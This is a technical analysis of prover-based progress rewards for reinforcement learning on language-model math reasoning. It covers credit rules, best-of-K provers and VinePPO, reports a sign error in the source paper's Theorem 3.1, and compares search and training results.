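This also gives a simple interpretation of α. Without its baseline, the effective reward is Qπ + αQμ, which equals (1 + α) times the chance of success if the prover finishes the solution with probability α/(1 + α) and the base policy finishes it otherwise. After tuning on validation data, Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 for their 2-billion-parameter model and α = 3 for the 9-billion-parameter one. The prover's success rate therefore had five sixths of the weight for the smaller model and three quarters for the larger one.

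The choice of credit rule can matter a lot when a solution fails. Suppose the prover's success rate is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.7 after the second, and 0 after the third, which gives a wrong answer.

| Step | Vμ, before the step | Qμ, after the step | One-step credit | Summed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

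One-step credit reinforces the two helpful steps and discourages only the mistake. Summed credit discourages all three, and it discourages the second step more than the first because the prover's chance of success was higher by then. The summed credits balance out over many solutions. If the same two steps led to a correct answer, the credits would be +0.8, +0.5 and +0.3. But a base policy that almost never finishes correctly from this point will rarely receive those positive credits. One-step credit can reinforce the helpful steps even if the base policy has never solved the problem, which is why Setlur and colleagues associate Aμ with exploration and Qπ with exploitation.

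One-step credit doesn't reward padding either, since a restatement that leaves the prover's success rate unchanged scores zero. It also gives the model no reason to make mistakes in order to correct them. A false line that lowers the prover's success rate by 0.3 gets −0.3, and a correction that restores it gets +0.3, but the false line gets no share of that later gain. Summed credit discourages the trick for a different reason. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but looping can't raise the total.

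If a developer passes progress scores to a standard reinforcement learning library as per-step rewards, the library may add up all future rewards by default. The prover would then have no effect on the average update, even though the logs would show detailed scores for every step. Setlur and colleagues describe a learned baseline that predicts the average of Qπ + αAμ at each prefix, which is the right baseline for one-step credit but not for summed credit.

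Discounting later progress is a compromise between the two rules. If each step of delay halves the later scores, the credits in the table become +0.225, −0.15 and −0.7, so the first step is still reinforced but the second isn't. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, also starts from potential-based shaping and turns one-step differences in potential into an advantage signal. The shaping theorem is about the total of those differences, so it doesn't automatically apply to a method that uses them one at a time.

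Kim and Yun compared the two credit rules directly. With 32 attempts per problem, crediting each tactic with only its own score solved 57.1 percent of MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, compared with 55.3 percent under summed credit. With 64 attempts, the rates were 59.2 and 57.5 percent. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, the gaps were only 0.5 and 0.4 points. Kim and Yun found summed credit unstable and attributed this to the lack of a value function to control its scale and variance. Their result is only indirect evidence about provers, because their fixed scores don't telescope to the outcome, so a long valid proof gets a higher total than a short one.

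### When the base policy is its own prover

If the prover and the base policy are the same, both credit rules agree on average. The effective reward becomes

Qπ + αAπ = (1 + α)Qπ − αVπ

Vπ is a baseline, so the average update is again 1 + α times the outcome-only update. Setlur and colleagues describe the two updates as exactly the same, which is true apart from this factor. With α = 5, the update is six times as large, which is much like raising the learning rate. They used the Adam optimiser, which scales updates according to their recent size and so would cancel most of the difference. They also used a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the factor still has some effect there because a larger reward makes the penalty relatively weaker.

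This equivalence requires the prover to be updated whenever the base policy is, because a frozen copy differs from the base policy after the first update. Setlur and colleagues froze the provers in their training runs, and they report that the base policy overtook the provers within a few gradient steps.

Even with an up-to-date prover, two rewards that produce the same average update can lead to different learning, because one can be noisier. The detour through 7⁵ in the remainder problem lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4. With an outcome reward and a perfect baseline, its credit is +0.5 in the 40 percent of solutions that end correctly and −0.5 in the others. The average of −0.1 matches the drop in the chance of success, but training still reinforces the detour in the solutions that end correctly. Estimating progress from eight rollouts before the step and eight after it gives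 the same average and reduces the standard deviation of the credit from 0.49 to about 0.25.

Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this idea. At each step of a training solution, VinePPO samples K rollouts from the current policy and uses the change in their success rate as the step's advantage. VinePPO uses the rollouts only to estimate values, not as training data. The resulting policy gradient is correct on average even with K = 1.

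They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K, giving every method 64 solutions per question. VinePPO used the same settings as PPO and changed only the advantage estimates. It consistently achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried. It also matched their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though generating the extra rollouts made each iteration slower. At a given training accuracy, its test accuracy was also higher.

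These results weaken Setlur and colleagues' argument that a model's own progress adds nothing to outcome rewards because a standard policy gradient algorithm already computes advantages. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value network, which is supposed to supply those advantages, was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps. Its estimates were also biased, so VinePPO's lead over PPO may come partly from removing bias. The comparison with RLOO, which uses the average reward of other attempts at the same problem as its baseline, is more informative. RLOO and VinePPO optimize the same outcome reward with gradients that are equal on average, so a different objective can't explain VinePPO's better results.

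Theoretical work suggests something similar. Jia and colleagues prove that, when learning from a fixed set of solutions, outcome rewards are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the limitations of algorithms. Their result assumes that the data covers the relevant steps well, which is again hard to achieve for text.

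Gains from a separate prover are hard to interpret. The prover might provide information that the base policy's own success rate doesn't, or a trained verifier might give less noisy estimates than single outcomes do. Separating these explanations would require comparing a different prover with an up-to-date copy of the base policy, using the same number of rollouts for each. Setlur and colleagues write that they were unable to run training in which the prover changed along with the base policy.

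### What one-step credit can cost

Unlike potential-based shaping, one-step credit is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. It favours steps after which the prover does well, which may not be the steps after which the base policy could do best.

The two-step task from Jia and colleagues shows how a progress reward can favour the worse route. Depending on the final choice, route B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and route C gives 2/3 or 1/2. The prover always makes the worse final choice. Suppose the base policy has already learned the better final choice on both routes. Without the baseline, the effective reward is 1 for entering B and 2/3 + α/2 for entering C. If α is greater than 2/3, training favours C, and the base policy ends up earning 2/3 instead of 1.

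With exact scores and rewards of only 0 and 1, the prover can affect which correct solution a policy prefers, but it can't make a policy that is able to learn any solution prefer a wrong one to a correct one. At the last step, Qπ and Qμ both equal the outcome, so training favours a correct ending wherever one exists. One step earlier, a step that leaves a correct ending available has Qπ = 1, because the policy has learned to finish from there. A step that rules out a correct ending has Qπ = Qμ = 0, because no policy can succeed after it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the problem.

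Real models have limited skill, so they don't meet these conditions. Verifier errors are another risk. Suppose a verifier estimates the prover's success rate as 0.4 from a dead end and 0.1 from a step where the base policy always succeeds. With α = 5, the effective rewards without the baseline are 2.0 for the dead end and 1.5 for the good step, so training favours the dead end. Under summed credit, the 0.4 would cancel as long as the last score was the checked outcome.

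Reducing α to zero during training would restore the original objective by the end, but the policy would be slow to unlearn what it had learned before then. Setlur and colleagues analyse an idealised update that multiplies each step's probability by exp(learning rate × effective reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the two-step task with α = 5, each update raises the log-odds of route C over route B by about 2.17 times the learning rate. With α = 0, each update lowers them by only 0.33 times the learning rate, so undoing one earlier update takes 6.5 new ones. Actual training would recover even more slowly, because it learns from samples and a policy that has nearly abandoned route B will rarely try it. It would be safer to reduce α while the base policy still uses several methods.

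### The link to imitation learning

If α is very large, the outcome term hardly matters, and training favours whichever step gives the prover the best chance of success. This resembles imitation learning, in which a learner tries to match an expert. Setlur and colleagues compare their progress term to methods by Ross and Bagnell (2014) and Sun and colleagues (2017), in which the learner optimises the expert's advantage.

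At any prefix, the step with the most progress under the expert has progress of at least zero, because the expert's steps average zero progress. A learner that always takes such steps has nonnegative total progress, so by the performance difference lemma it succeeds at least as often as the expert. But progress is measured as if the expert will write the rest. In the two-step task, the learner earns 2/3, which is more than the expert's maximum of 1/2 but less than the 1 available on route B.

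A second round that used the trained learner as the prover could close the gap. If the learner had practised on route B often enough to find the final step that earns 1, its own success rate would now favour entering B. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would increase their gains, though a prover that always matched the base policy would make progress rewards equivalent to outcome rewards again.

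To get past the prover's limits, they keep Qπ in the effective reward, so that the base policy can learn from successes the prover would not have achieved. They also allow the prover to be weaker than the base policy, provided it can distinguish between the base policy's steps. Imitation learning would gain little from an expert weaker than the learner. In a related method they cite (Chang et al., 2023), a guide policy completes the learner's unfinished texts, and the learner trains on those completions. Under a progress reward, however, the base policy trains only on its own steps, and the prover contributes only its success rates.

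## Which prover policies give an informative signal

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the choice of prover with two equations, 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The base policy sometimes generates a sound step, a plan to eliminate y, and sometimes a false one, that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. It struggles to finish correctly after either step. A very capable prover solves the problem after both, and its output after the false step includes a note that the implication seems incorrect. Its success rate is close to 1 before and after each step, so both steps have progress near zero. A moderately skilled prover succeeds only after the sound step, so its progress scores distinguish the two.

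A very weak prover also gives progress scores near zero, because it fails both before and after any step the base policy writes.

A prover that almost always fails or almost always succeeds gives little signal, because its success rate can't vary much between candidate steps. Let m be the prover's success rate from a given prefix, averaged over the next steps the base policy might write. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance across those steps is at most m(1 − m). Their standard deviation is therefore at most 0.1 when m is 0.01 or 0.99, but can be as high as 0.5 when m is 0.5.

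A moderate success rate makes a large spread possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the spread depends on how the prover performs after the base policy's steps. A prover that ignores the prefix, restarts the problem and succeeds half the time has a success rate of 0.5 after every step, so all its progress scores are zero. Conversely, a prover that is excellent on the bare problem can still be informative if it builds on whatever it receives, because an incorrect step would then lead it to a wrong answer.

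Setlur and colleagues describe a good prover using two quantities. Distinguishability is the variance of the prover's progress over the steps that the base policy might write from a prefix:

Var[Aμ(s, a)], with a drawn from π

Alignment is the average product of the two policies' advantages over the same steps:

E[Aμ(s, a) · Aπ(s, a)], with a drawn from π

Alignment is positive if steps that help the prover also tend to help the base policy, and negative if they tend to hurt it. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it distinguishes the base policy's steps more strongly than the base policy does and is not too misaligned with it.

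### What a single update gains

Theorem 3.1 in the paper relates these quantities to the improvement from one training update. It uses the idealised exponential update from the previous section, with a small learning rate λ and with α set to 1. In the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the theorem states that for some constant C > 0,

average gain in success rate ≥ Cλ · Var[Aμ] + Cλ · E[AμAπ]

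where both sides are averages over a distribution of prefixes.

This claim is doubtful. It implies that a prover with strong preferences unrelated to what helps the base policy would still guarantee an improvement, because its variance would be positive and its alignment zero. A short calculation, not from the paper, gives a different result.

By the performance difference lemma, the gain in success rate is the average of the old policy's advantage Aπ over the steps that the new policy writes. When λ is small, the new probability of a step is approximately

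π(a | s) · [1 + λ(Aπ(s, a) + αAμ(s, a) − αm′)]

where m′ is the average of Aμ over the base policy's steps. Multiplying by Aπ and adding over the steps gives the gain. Since Aπ averages zero under the base policy, the 1 and the m′ contribute nothing, which leaves

gain ≈ λ · (Var[Aπ] + α · E[AπAμ])

for each prefix that the base policy visits. The first term is the gain from training on the outcome alone. The second is the prover's contribution, and it depends on alignment. The prover's own variance doesn't appear.

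The difference comes from a sign error in the paper's proof. The proof writes the gain as a KL divergence, which measures how far the update moved the policy, plus a normalising term, minus the new policy's average of Aμ. It drops the KL divergence, which can't be negative, and replaces the normalising term with a lower bound, the old policy's average of Aμ. That leaves the old average minus the new one, but the next line of the proof has the new average minus the old one. With the correct sign, the proof shows only that the gain is at least

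−λ · (Var[Aμ] + E[AμAπ])

This is true, but the right-hand side is usually negative, so it guarantees nothing useful. The amounts the proof discarded add up to λ · Var[Aπ + Aμ], and restoring them gives the formula above with α = 1.

The last line of the proof contains another sign error. It subtracts the alignment term, while the theorem adds it. Taken literally, this line would make disagreement between the two policies beneficial. Both errors appear in the October 2024 version of the paper and in the ICLR version.

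An example with one decision and invented numbers shows that the printed inequality can fail. In it, the base policy chooses between two steps with equal probability, and its behaviour after the choice stays fixed.

| Step | Base success Qπ | Prover success Qμ | Aπ | Aμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

(The last column measures the prover's progress from its average over the base policy's steps. Using the prover's own average instead would shift both entries equally, which affects neither the variance nor the alignment.)

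The prover's variance is 0.04 and the alignment is −0.02, so the printed expression equals +0.02. The base policy's variance is 0.01, so the correct expression equals 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the probability of step 1 from 0.5 to about 0.495, and the base policy's success rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.499. The printed inequality is false for every positive constant C, because its lower bound is positive and the gain is negative.

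### When a larger spread helps

The prover's variance still matters, but only through alignment. Let σπ and σμ be the standard deviations of the two policies' advantages over the base policy's steps, and let c be the correlation between them. The gain is then

λ · σπ · (σπ + αcσμ)

If the two policies tend to agree, c is positive and a prover with more spread produces a larger gain, but if they tend to disagree, more spread does more damage. If the base policy has the same chance of success after every step, σπ is zero and no prover can improve the base policy's success rate at that prefix by changing this one choice. The two properties that Setlur and colleagues look for, agreement and spread, are therefore sensible, but their effects multiply rather than add.

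The formula also shows that alignment matters more when α is large. The prover makes the update harmful if the correlation c is below −σπ/(ασμ). If the two spreads are equal and α is 5, the value Setlur and colleagues used to train their 2-billion-parameter model, this threshold is −0.2.

A prover may produce a larger gain from one update simply because the update is larger. For a given change in the policy, measured by KL divergence, following Aπ alone gives the largest immediate gain. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the gain is the inner product of Aπ and the update direction, which is largest when the two point the same way. With exact values and a freely chosen learning rate, a separate prover can therefore match the base policy's own progress over one update but can't beat it. Any argument for a separate prover must depend on noisy estimates or on effects over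 many updates.

The effects over many updates could be large. Suppose the base policy opens a hard problem with a useful step 10 percent of the time, finishes correctly from there 1 percent of the time, and never succeeds otherwise. Then one attempt in a thousand is correct. If training on a prover's progress scores makes the policy almost always open with the useful step, about one attempt in a hundred is correct, and the outcome reward has about ten times as many correct solutions to reinforce.

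Even the harmful update in the table might help later. Step 2 could begin a method that the prover can use reliably but the base policy cannot yet. If further training raises the base policy's success rate with that method from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain outweighs the small initial loss. But the base policy might never be able to carry out the method. The advantages in the table are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on a single update can distinguish them.

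*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines the extreme case in which the base policy earns no reward. The researchers tried progress rewards with several provers and found it hard to obtain a helpful one. If none of the prover's rollouts succeed, every progress score is also zero. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy stabilised training but did not help solve the hard task. The researchers suspect that their provers were poorly aligned with the policy they were training.

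When the base policy never succeeds, alignment in the theorem's sense is exactly zero for every prover, so it can't explain that failure. The printed theorem would still guarantee an improvement from any prover with some spread, whereas the corrected formula gives an immediate gain of zero. The failure fits the corrected formula better, although a whole training run can fail for many other reasons. The provers may still have been poorly aligned in a looser sense, favouring openings that the base policy could not learn to complete.

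### Provers weaker than the base policy

Setlur and colleagues claim that a weak prover can improve a stronger base policy, and they support this with Proposition F.1. Let δ be the average gap between the two policies' success rates V. They assume that the prover's advantages vary more than the base policy's, and that the two policies' Q values differ on average by at least a constant k times δ. Under these assumptions, one update improves the base policy by an amount at least proportional to δ².

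The proof first tries to show that the prover's spread must be at least proportional to δ. It bounds the average difference between the Q values by δ + σπ + σμ. If that difference is at least kδ, then

σπ + σμ ≥ (k − 1)δ

This is useful only if k is greater than 1, which the proposition doesn't require. A prover whose success rate is about 0.2 lower than the base policy's after every step satisfies the condition with k = 1. Both policies may barely distinguish between steps, in which case the gain is tiny however large δ is.

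The proof then applies Theorem 3.1, so it also has the same sign error. If we lower the prover's success rates in the earlier table from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.6, and the prover chooses the two steps equally often, it averages 0.4, which makes it weaker than the base policy at 0.5. The gap δ is 0.1, the Q values differ by 0.3 on average, and the prover's spread is twice the base policy's. These numbers satisfy every condition with k = 3, but the update still lowers the base policy's success rate by 0.01λ.

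In the October 2024 version, Setlur and colleagues add that the misalignment is at most proportional to δ². The variance term is also proportional to δ², so this bound doesn't establish which of the two is larger.

A more modest version of the claim holds. A weaker prover can help if it ranks the steps in the same order as the base policy and its success rate varies more between them. Suppose the weak prover succeeds 60 percent of the time after step 1 and 20 percent after step 2. Its average is still 0.4, but it now ranks the two steps as the base policy does. The gain becomes 0.01λ + 0.02λ = 0.03λ, three times what the outcome reward alone would give at the same learning rate. A small language model could easily meet this condition if it can't recover from a false line, while a larger one often can.

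### Best-of-K provers

Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with best-of-K policies built from the base policy itself. With a perfect checker, the formula given earlier for best-of-8 holds for any K:

Qμ = 1 − (1 − Qπ)ᴷ

Raising K makes the prover stronger, but how this affects the prover's ability to distinguish steps depends on how often the base policy succeeds. The table shows the gap in success rate between the two steps in each pair at different values of K.

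| Base success after the two steps | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

With K = 4, the gap between Qπ values of 0.02 and 0.10 more than triples, while the gap between 0.50 and 0.70 shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The formula multiplies a small difference in Qπ by K(1 − Qπ)ᴷ⁻¹. This factor exceeds 1 only when Qπ is below about 0.37 for K = 4, or below about 0.11 for K = 32. A large K is therefore useful only where the base policy rarely succeeds, and a K that works well early in training may become too large as the base policy improves.

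A best-of-K prover ranks steps from the same prefix in the same order as the base policy, because Qμ always rises with Qπ. Its alignment with the base policy therefore can't be negative, which rules out the kind of harm in the earlier example. But the prover adds no new information about which of those steps is better. In the October 2024 version, Setlur and colleagues calculate the best-of-K values from a trained model's predictions of Qπ, without sampling any rollouts from the prover. The ICLR version instead describes training verifiers to predict both Qπ and Qμ. When Qμ is calculated from predicted Qπ, any error in the prediction scales by roughly the same factor as the real differences between steps.

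In beam search, a best-of-K bonus can therefore only affect comparisons between steps from different prefixes. For example, a step that raises the base policy's success rate from 0.05 to 0.10 and one that raises it from 0.60 to 0.65 both have progress of 0.05 under the base policy. Under best-of-4, the first has progress of 0.16 and the second only 0.01. Most of the bonus goes to improvements on prefixes where success is still unlikely.

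Setlur and colleagues state in Remark 3.1 that when Qπ is no larger than about 1/K everywhere, a best-of-K prover increases distinguishability by a factor on the order of K² and worsens alignment by at most a factor on the order of K. The K² factor arises because 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ ≈ KQ for small Q, which makes every advantage about K times as large and the variance about K² times as large.

The same approximation shows that alignment actually improves, from Var[Aπ] when the base policy is its own prover to K · Var[Aπ]. The corrected formula for the gain then gives

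λ · (1 + αK) · Var[Aπ]

The benefit grows in proportion to K, not K². If the approximation held at all success rates, the update would be the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + αK. Best-of-K changes the direction of training only because the approximation is inaccurate at higher success rates, which gives hard problems more weight relative to easy ones.

Setlur and colleagues tested best-of-K provers in beam search, with K = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The base policy was Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned on MATH. Best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam size. This is consistent with the argument about informative provers, since best-of-4 was neither the weakest nor the strongest prover tested.

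The formula roughly explains why 4 might have been the right number. Among these five values of K, K = 4 magnifies small differences the most when Qπ is between about 0.16 and 0.29. After further fine-tuning, the same model solved about 15 percent of test problems, which is close to that range. But that average includes many problems the model almost never solves and some it nearly always does, so the match only makes the explanation plausible. A stronger base policy might well do better with a smaller K.

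### A task with a hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first compared provers on an artificial task where they could calculate success rates almost exactly. The policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward of 1 if they contain the full hidden five-token sequence, and 0 otherwise.

The prover is a procedure with an adjustable strength. Whenever the latest tokens match the beginning of the hidden sequence, it favours the next correct token with a weight equal to its strength and treats all other tokens alike. The base policy is a small neural network that the researchers first trained to imitate a prover of strength 5. They then trained it by policy gradient for 10,000 iterations, either with α = 1 or with the outcome reward alone.

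With a prover of strength 10, the base policy reached 100 percent accuracy in 350 iterations according to the October 2024 version, or in fewer than 1,000 according to the ICLR version. Training on the outcome reward alone took more than 10,000 iterations, according to the ICLR version. The difference between the first two figures is unexplained, but the advantage is large with either one.

Progress rewards helped only when the prover's strength was between 8 and 15. Weaker provers rarely completed the sequence even when the base policy had already written part of it, and stronger ones completed it almost equally often from any prefix. Accordingly, maps of progress scores for individual tokens show much larger scores for a prover of strength 10 than for one of strength 100.

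The partly trained policies also differed in Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. After 100 iterations, Pass@N grew five times as fast with N for the policy trained with progress rewards as for the policy trained on outcomes. Only the policy trained with progress rewards had learned to write parts of the hidden sequence, so sampling from it repeatedly was more likely to produce the whole sequence.

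This is good evidence that a prover can help over many updates. Verifier errors can't explain the difference, because the researchers estimated each value from more than 100 rollouts. Larger updates are also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers used the Adam optimiser here too.

But the task almost guarantees alignment. There is only one hidden sequence, and every prover favours its next token, so a prover can't favour a method that the base policy can't carry out. All the useful provers were also stronger than the initial base policy. They became weaker than the base policy only once training had succeeded, so the task provides little evidence about starting with a weaker prover.

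### Provers of different sizes on mathematics problems

For mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues also tried as provers Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on MATH. In beam search with a beam size of 16, the 9B prover worked best for the 2B base policy, and the 27B prover worked best for the 9B base policy. For the 27B base policy, the 9B prover beat the 27B prover.

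How to interpret that last result depends on which version of the paper describes the provers correctly. The October 2024 version says they were the three fine-tuned models. In that case, the 27B prover was the same as the 27B base policy, and the result shows that a smaller, separate model worked better as a prover than the base policy itself. The ICLR text says the provers were best-of-4 policies built from the three models. The 27B prover would then have been considerably stronger than its base policy, and may have done worse simply because it succeeded from too many prefixes. Both readings support the view that a stronger prover isn't always better, but only the first directly compares progress under a weaker prover with progress under the base policy.

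The weight α complicates all the search comparisons. Setlur and colleagues chose 0.5 for the 2B and 9B base policies and 0.2 for the 27B one by running beam search with each base policy as its own prover. According to the October 2024 version, they then used the same value for every other prover with that base policy. A prover with small progress scores therefore had little influence on the search, even if its scores ranked prefixes well, and it might have done better with a larger α. The comparisons may partly reflect the size of the scores rather than their quality. Setlur and colleagues found that α values from 0.2 to 0.6 improved on Qπ alone for all three base policies, but they tested this with each base policy as its own prover, so it doesn't show that the ranking of provers would stay the same with a different α.

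The reinforcement learning experiments compared only two provers, the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models, and kept each fixed during training. The 2B prover worked better for both the 2B and the 9B base policy. The 9B prover was a copy of an earlier stage of the 9B base policy, so a much smaller model gave that policy a more useful signal than an earlier version of itself did.

The training results are the paper's best evidence for weak provers, but they don't fully agree with the search results, where the 9B prover was best for the 2B base policy. Closeness to the base policy can't explain the training results, since the 2B prover is close to the 2B base policy but not to the 9B one. The two sets of results may differ because the base policy changes during training but not during search, or because training used a much larger α, which makes misalignment more harmful.

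Setlur and colleagues say the 9B prover performed worse in training because it is strong enough to complete a solution from most of the prefixes that the base policy writes. That is probably true of easy problems, but it can't be true of most problems in the dataset. The 9B model from which training started had already received additional fine-tuning, yet it solved only about 41 percent of the test problems. A 9B prover might still give little signal if it solved easy problems from almost any prefix and hard ones from almost none.

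They also tried to make the strong prover more informative by discounting its reward for each step it needed. Suppose each remaining step multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the prover always succeeds in ten steps. If the base policy takes a useful step that leaves nine to go, the discounted success rate rises from 0.35 to 0.39. Without discounting, the progress would be zero.

The 2B base policy still learned less from the discounted 9B prover than from the ordinary 2B prover. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the strong prover's tendency to ignore the base policy's work and write its own solution. It then needs ten steps whether it starts before or after the base policy's step, so progress is zero even with discounting. If they are right, the problem is both that the prover is too capable and that it doesn't use the prefix. The experiment didn't include the 9B prover without discounting,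 so it can't show whether discounting helped.

None of these experiments reports the distinguishability or alignment of the language-model provers, so they link the theory to the rankings only indirectly. Setlur and colleagues note that the right-hand side of their theorem is easy to compute for a given prover and a fixed base policy. The corrected expression, Var[Aπ] + αE[AπAμ], needs only the same estimates. Computing it for each candidate prover and comparing the results with the search and training rankings would show how well alignment explains those rankings.

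Choosing a prover for a base policy that keeps improving is harder, because both quantities change with every update. Setlur and colleagues leave this problem open, but suggest that training the prover and the base policy together in a two-player game might solve it.

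## The exploration argument and the search and training experiments

A model that never solves a problem learns nothing from a reward for solving it. Setlur and colleagues argue that progress rewards help with such problems, because they lead the base policy towards partial solutions that it can later complete. They call this exploration and consider it the main benefit of their method. The argument has four premises:

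1. Failed solutions often contain useful steps.
2. Outcome training makes those steps less likely.
3. Progress under a prover makes them more likely.
4. The base policy later learns to complete solutions that contain them.

### Useful steps in failed solutions

Suppose again that the base policy opens a hard problem with a useful step 10 percent of the time, finishes correctly from there 1 percent of the time, and never succeeds otherwise. Of every hundred solutions that contain the useful step, 99 fail. Solutions with a useful step also fail often, though to a lesser degree, whenever that step leaves the chance of success well below 1, so we can safely assume that failed solutions contain useful steps.

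The claim that outcome training discourages those steps is true of single solutions but false on average. With an accurate baseline of 0.001, every step of a failed solution gets a credit of −0.001. But the useful step also gets +0.999 in the 1 percent of its solutions that succeed, so its average credit is

0.01 × 0.999 − 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.009

This is the step's Qπ of 0.01 minus the baseline. Given enough samples, outcome training makes the useful step more likely.

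That takes many samples, because the credit has a standard deviation of about 0.1, eleven times its average. The signal only becomes as large as the noise after about 120 solutions containing the step, or 1,200 attempts at the problem. With 16 attempts, there is a 98.4 percent chance that all of them fail. GRPO, which compares each solution with the others in its group, then gives every solution an advantage of zero.

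Such groups are common even on less extreme problems. At a success rate of 5 percent, all 16 attempts fail 44 percent of the time, according to *Tev* (2026), a paper on training agents. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the share of problems on which Qwen2.5 models earned no reward. On MATH, it was 45.6 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 41.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, it was 82.9 and 79.2 percent. One pass of GRPO through the training problems lowered these shares by less than 6 percentage points. *VeriGate* adds that the penalty for moving away from the starting model still acts on these problems, so the model may drift or even unlearn something.

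Setlur and colleagues used a learned baseline instead of a group average. With this baseline, a group of failures still produces an update whenever the baseline is above zero, but the update contains no information about which steps were useful. If the base policy has no chance of success after any step, the outcome gradient is also zero on average, and more samples don't help.

### What the prover adds, and what it assumes

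Now suppose a prover solves the same problem 10 percent of the time from the start and 50 percent of the time after the useful step. With α = 5, the progress term adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the step's credit every time the base policy writes it, whether or not the solution succeeds. In 16 attempts, the base policy has an 81 percent chance of writing the step at least once but only a 1.6 percent chance of solving the problem, so it is much more likely to receive the progress reward than a reward for a correct solution.

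This works only if each step gets credit for just its own progress. Under summed credit, all failed solutions to a problem have the same total, so the totals can't distinguish them. *Tev* describes the same obstacle for agents that earn a reward for partly completed tasks. Pure potential-based shaping would set the potential of the final state to zero, and all failed attempts would again have the same total. The method therefore keeps the final potential, but loses the shaping guarantee. With a weight of 0.25 on partial completion, the reward can in the worst case favour a policy whose success rate is almost 20 percentage points lower.

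The last premise, that the base policy will learn to finish what it has started, is the weakest. The prover's success rate after a step measures what the prover can do from there, even if the step begins a method that the base policy can't learn. In that case, training still makes the base policy open with that step increasingly often, and other openings that might have worked become rarer. The alignment measure can't detect this on a problem that the base policy never solves, because the measure is then zero for every prover.

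### Exploration or guidance

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying actions whose consequences are still uncertain. A typical exploration bonus favours rarely visited states and shrinks with each visit, while an entropy bonus keeps the policy's choices random. A progress reward does neither, and with a fixed prover, a step's score stays the same however often the base policy has written it. Training can only reinforce steps that the base policy already writes occasionally.

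Guidance is therefore a more accurate name for it. Guidance can still broaden what a policy tries, because a policy that reaches a useful prefix more often also samples more continuations of that prefix. It can also narrow what the policy tries if the prover succeeds with only one method.

Setlur and colleagues compared progress under a prover with a rule closer to exploration in the usual sense, adapted from AlphaLLM, a 2024 tree-search system. The rule adds a bonus for prefixes whose sampled next steps differ greatly in value from the prefix itself, in either direction. Beam search with progress was 8 times more compute-efficient than with this rule. They describe the result as preliminary, and suggest that the rule did worse because it rewards large drops in the chance of success as well as large rises.

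### Search results

Setlur and colleagues used the same three fine-tuned Gemma 2 models as base policies in their main search experiments. The search sampled three candidate steps from each prefix in the beam and ranked them by Qπ + αAμ. The prover was a best-of-4 policy built from the base policy, and α was again 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the model.

The baseline for the search is re-ranking N complete solutions by an outcome reward model's scores. The compute multiple is how many times less compute the search needs to match the accuracy of re-ranking 128 solutions.

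| Base policy | Accuracy gain over re-ranking | Compute multiple in the charts | Compute multiple in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 points | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 points | 2 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8 points | 1.5 | 5 |

The charts and the text disagree about compute. A beam of size N samples three steps for every one that re-ranking samples, and according to the text, its figures allow for this. If only one set of figures included this adjustment, the two sets would differ by a factor of 3 for every model, but they differ by factors of 2, 5 and 3.3. The abstract and the appendix on compute give the range as 1.5 to 5, which is also the more cautious one to quote.

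Beam search with Qπ alone is a better comparison than re-ranking for judging progress scores, because it differs from the new method only in the scores, while re-ranking also differs in the search procedure. For the 9B model, Setlur and colleagues report that adding progress made beam search 8 times more compute-efficient. The earlier example of two competing beams could not provide such a measurement. But the size of the gain is uncertain. If the search with progress was only twice as efficient as re-ranking, as the chart indicates, then beam search with Qπ alone must have been four times less efficient than re-ranking. With the multiple of 10 given in the text instead of 2, beam search with Qπ alone would be slightly more efficient than re-ranking, which is easier to believe.

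Setlur and colleagues explain the gain by exploration. Ranking by Qπ can fill the beam with continuations of a few promising prefixes, while the progress term makes room for prefixes that have recently improved. In support, they show that beam search with progress had a higher Pass@N than either beam search with Qπ or independent sampling. Pass@N only asks whether any of the N solutions is correct, so a better choice of final answer can't explain the difference. (The text attributes this result to the 9B model, but the chart's title names the 2B one.)

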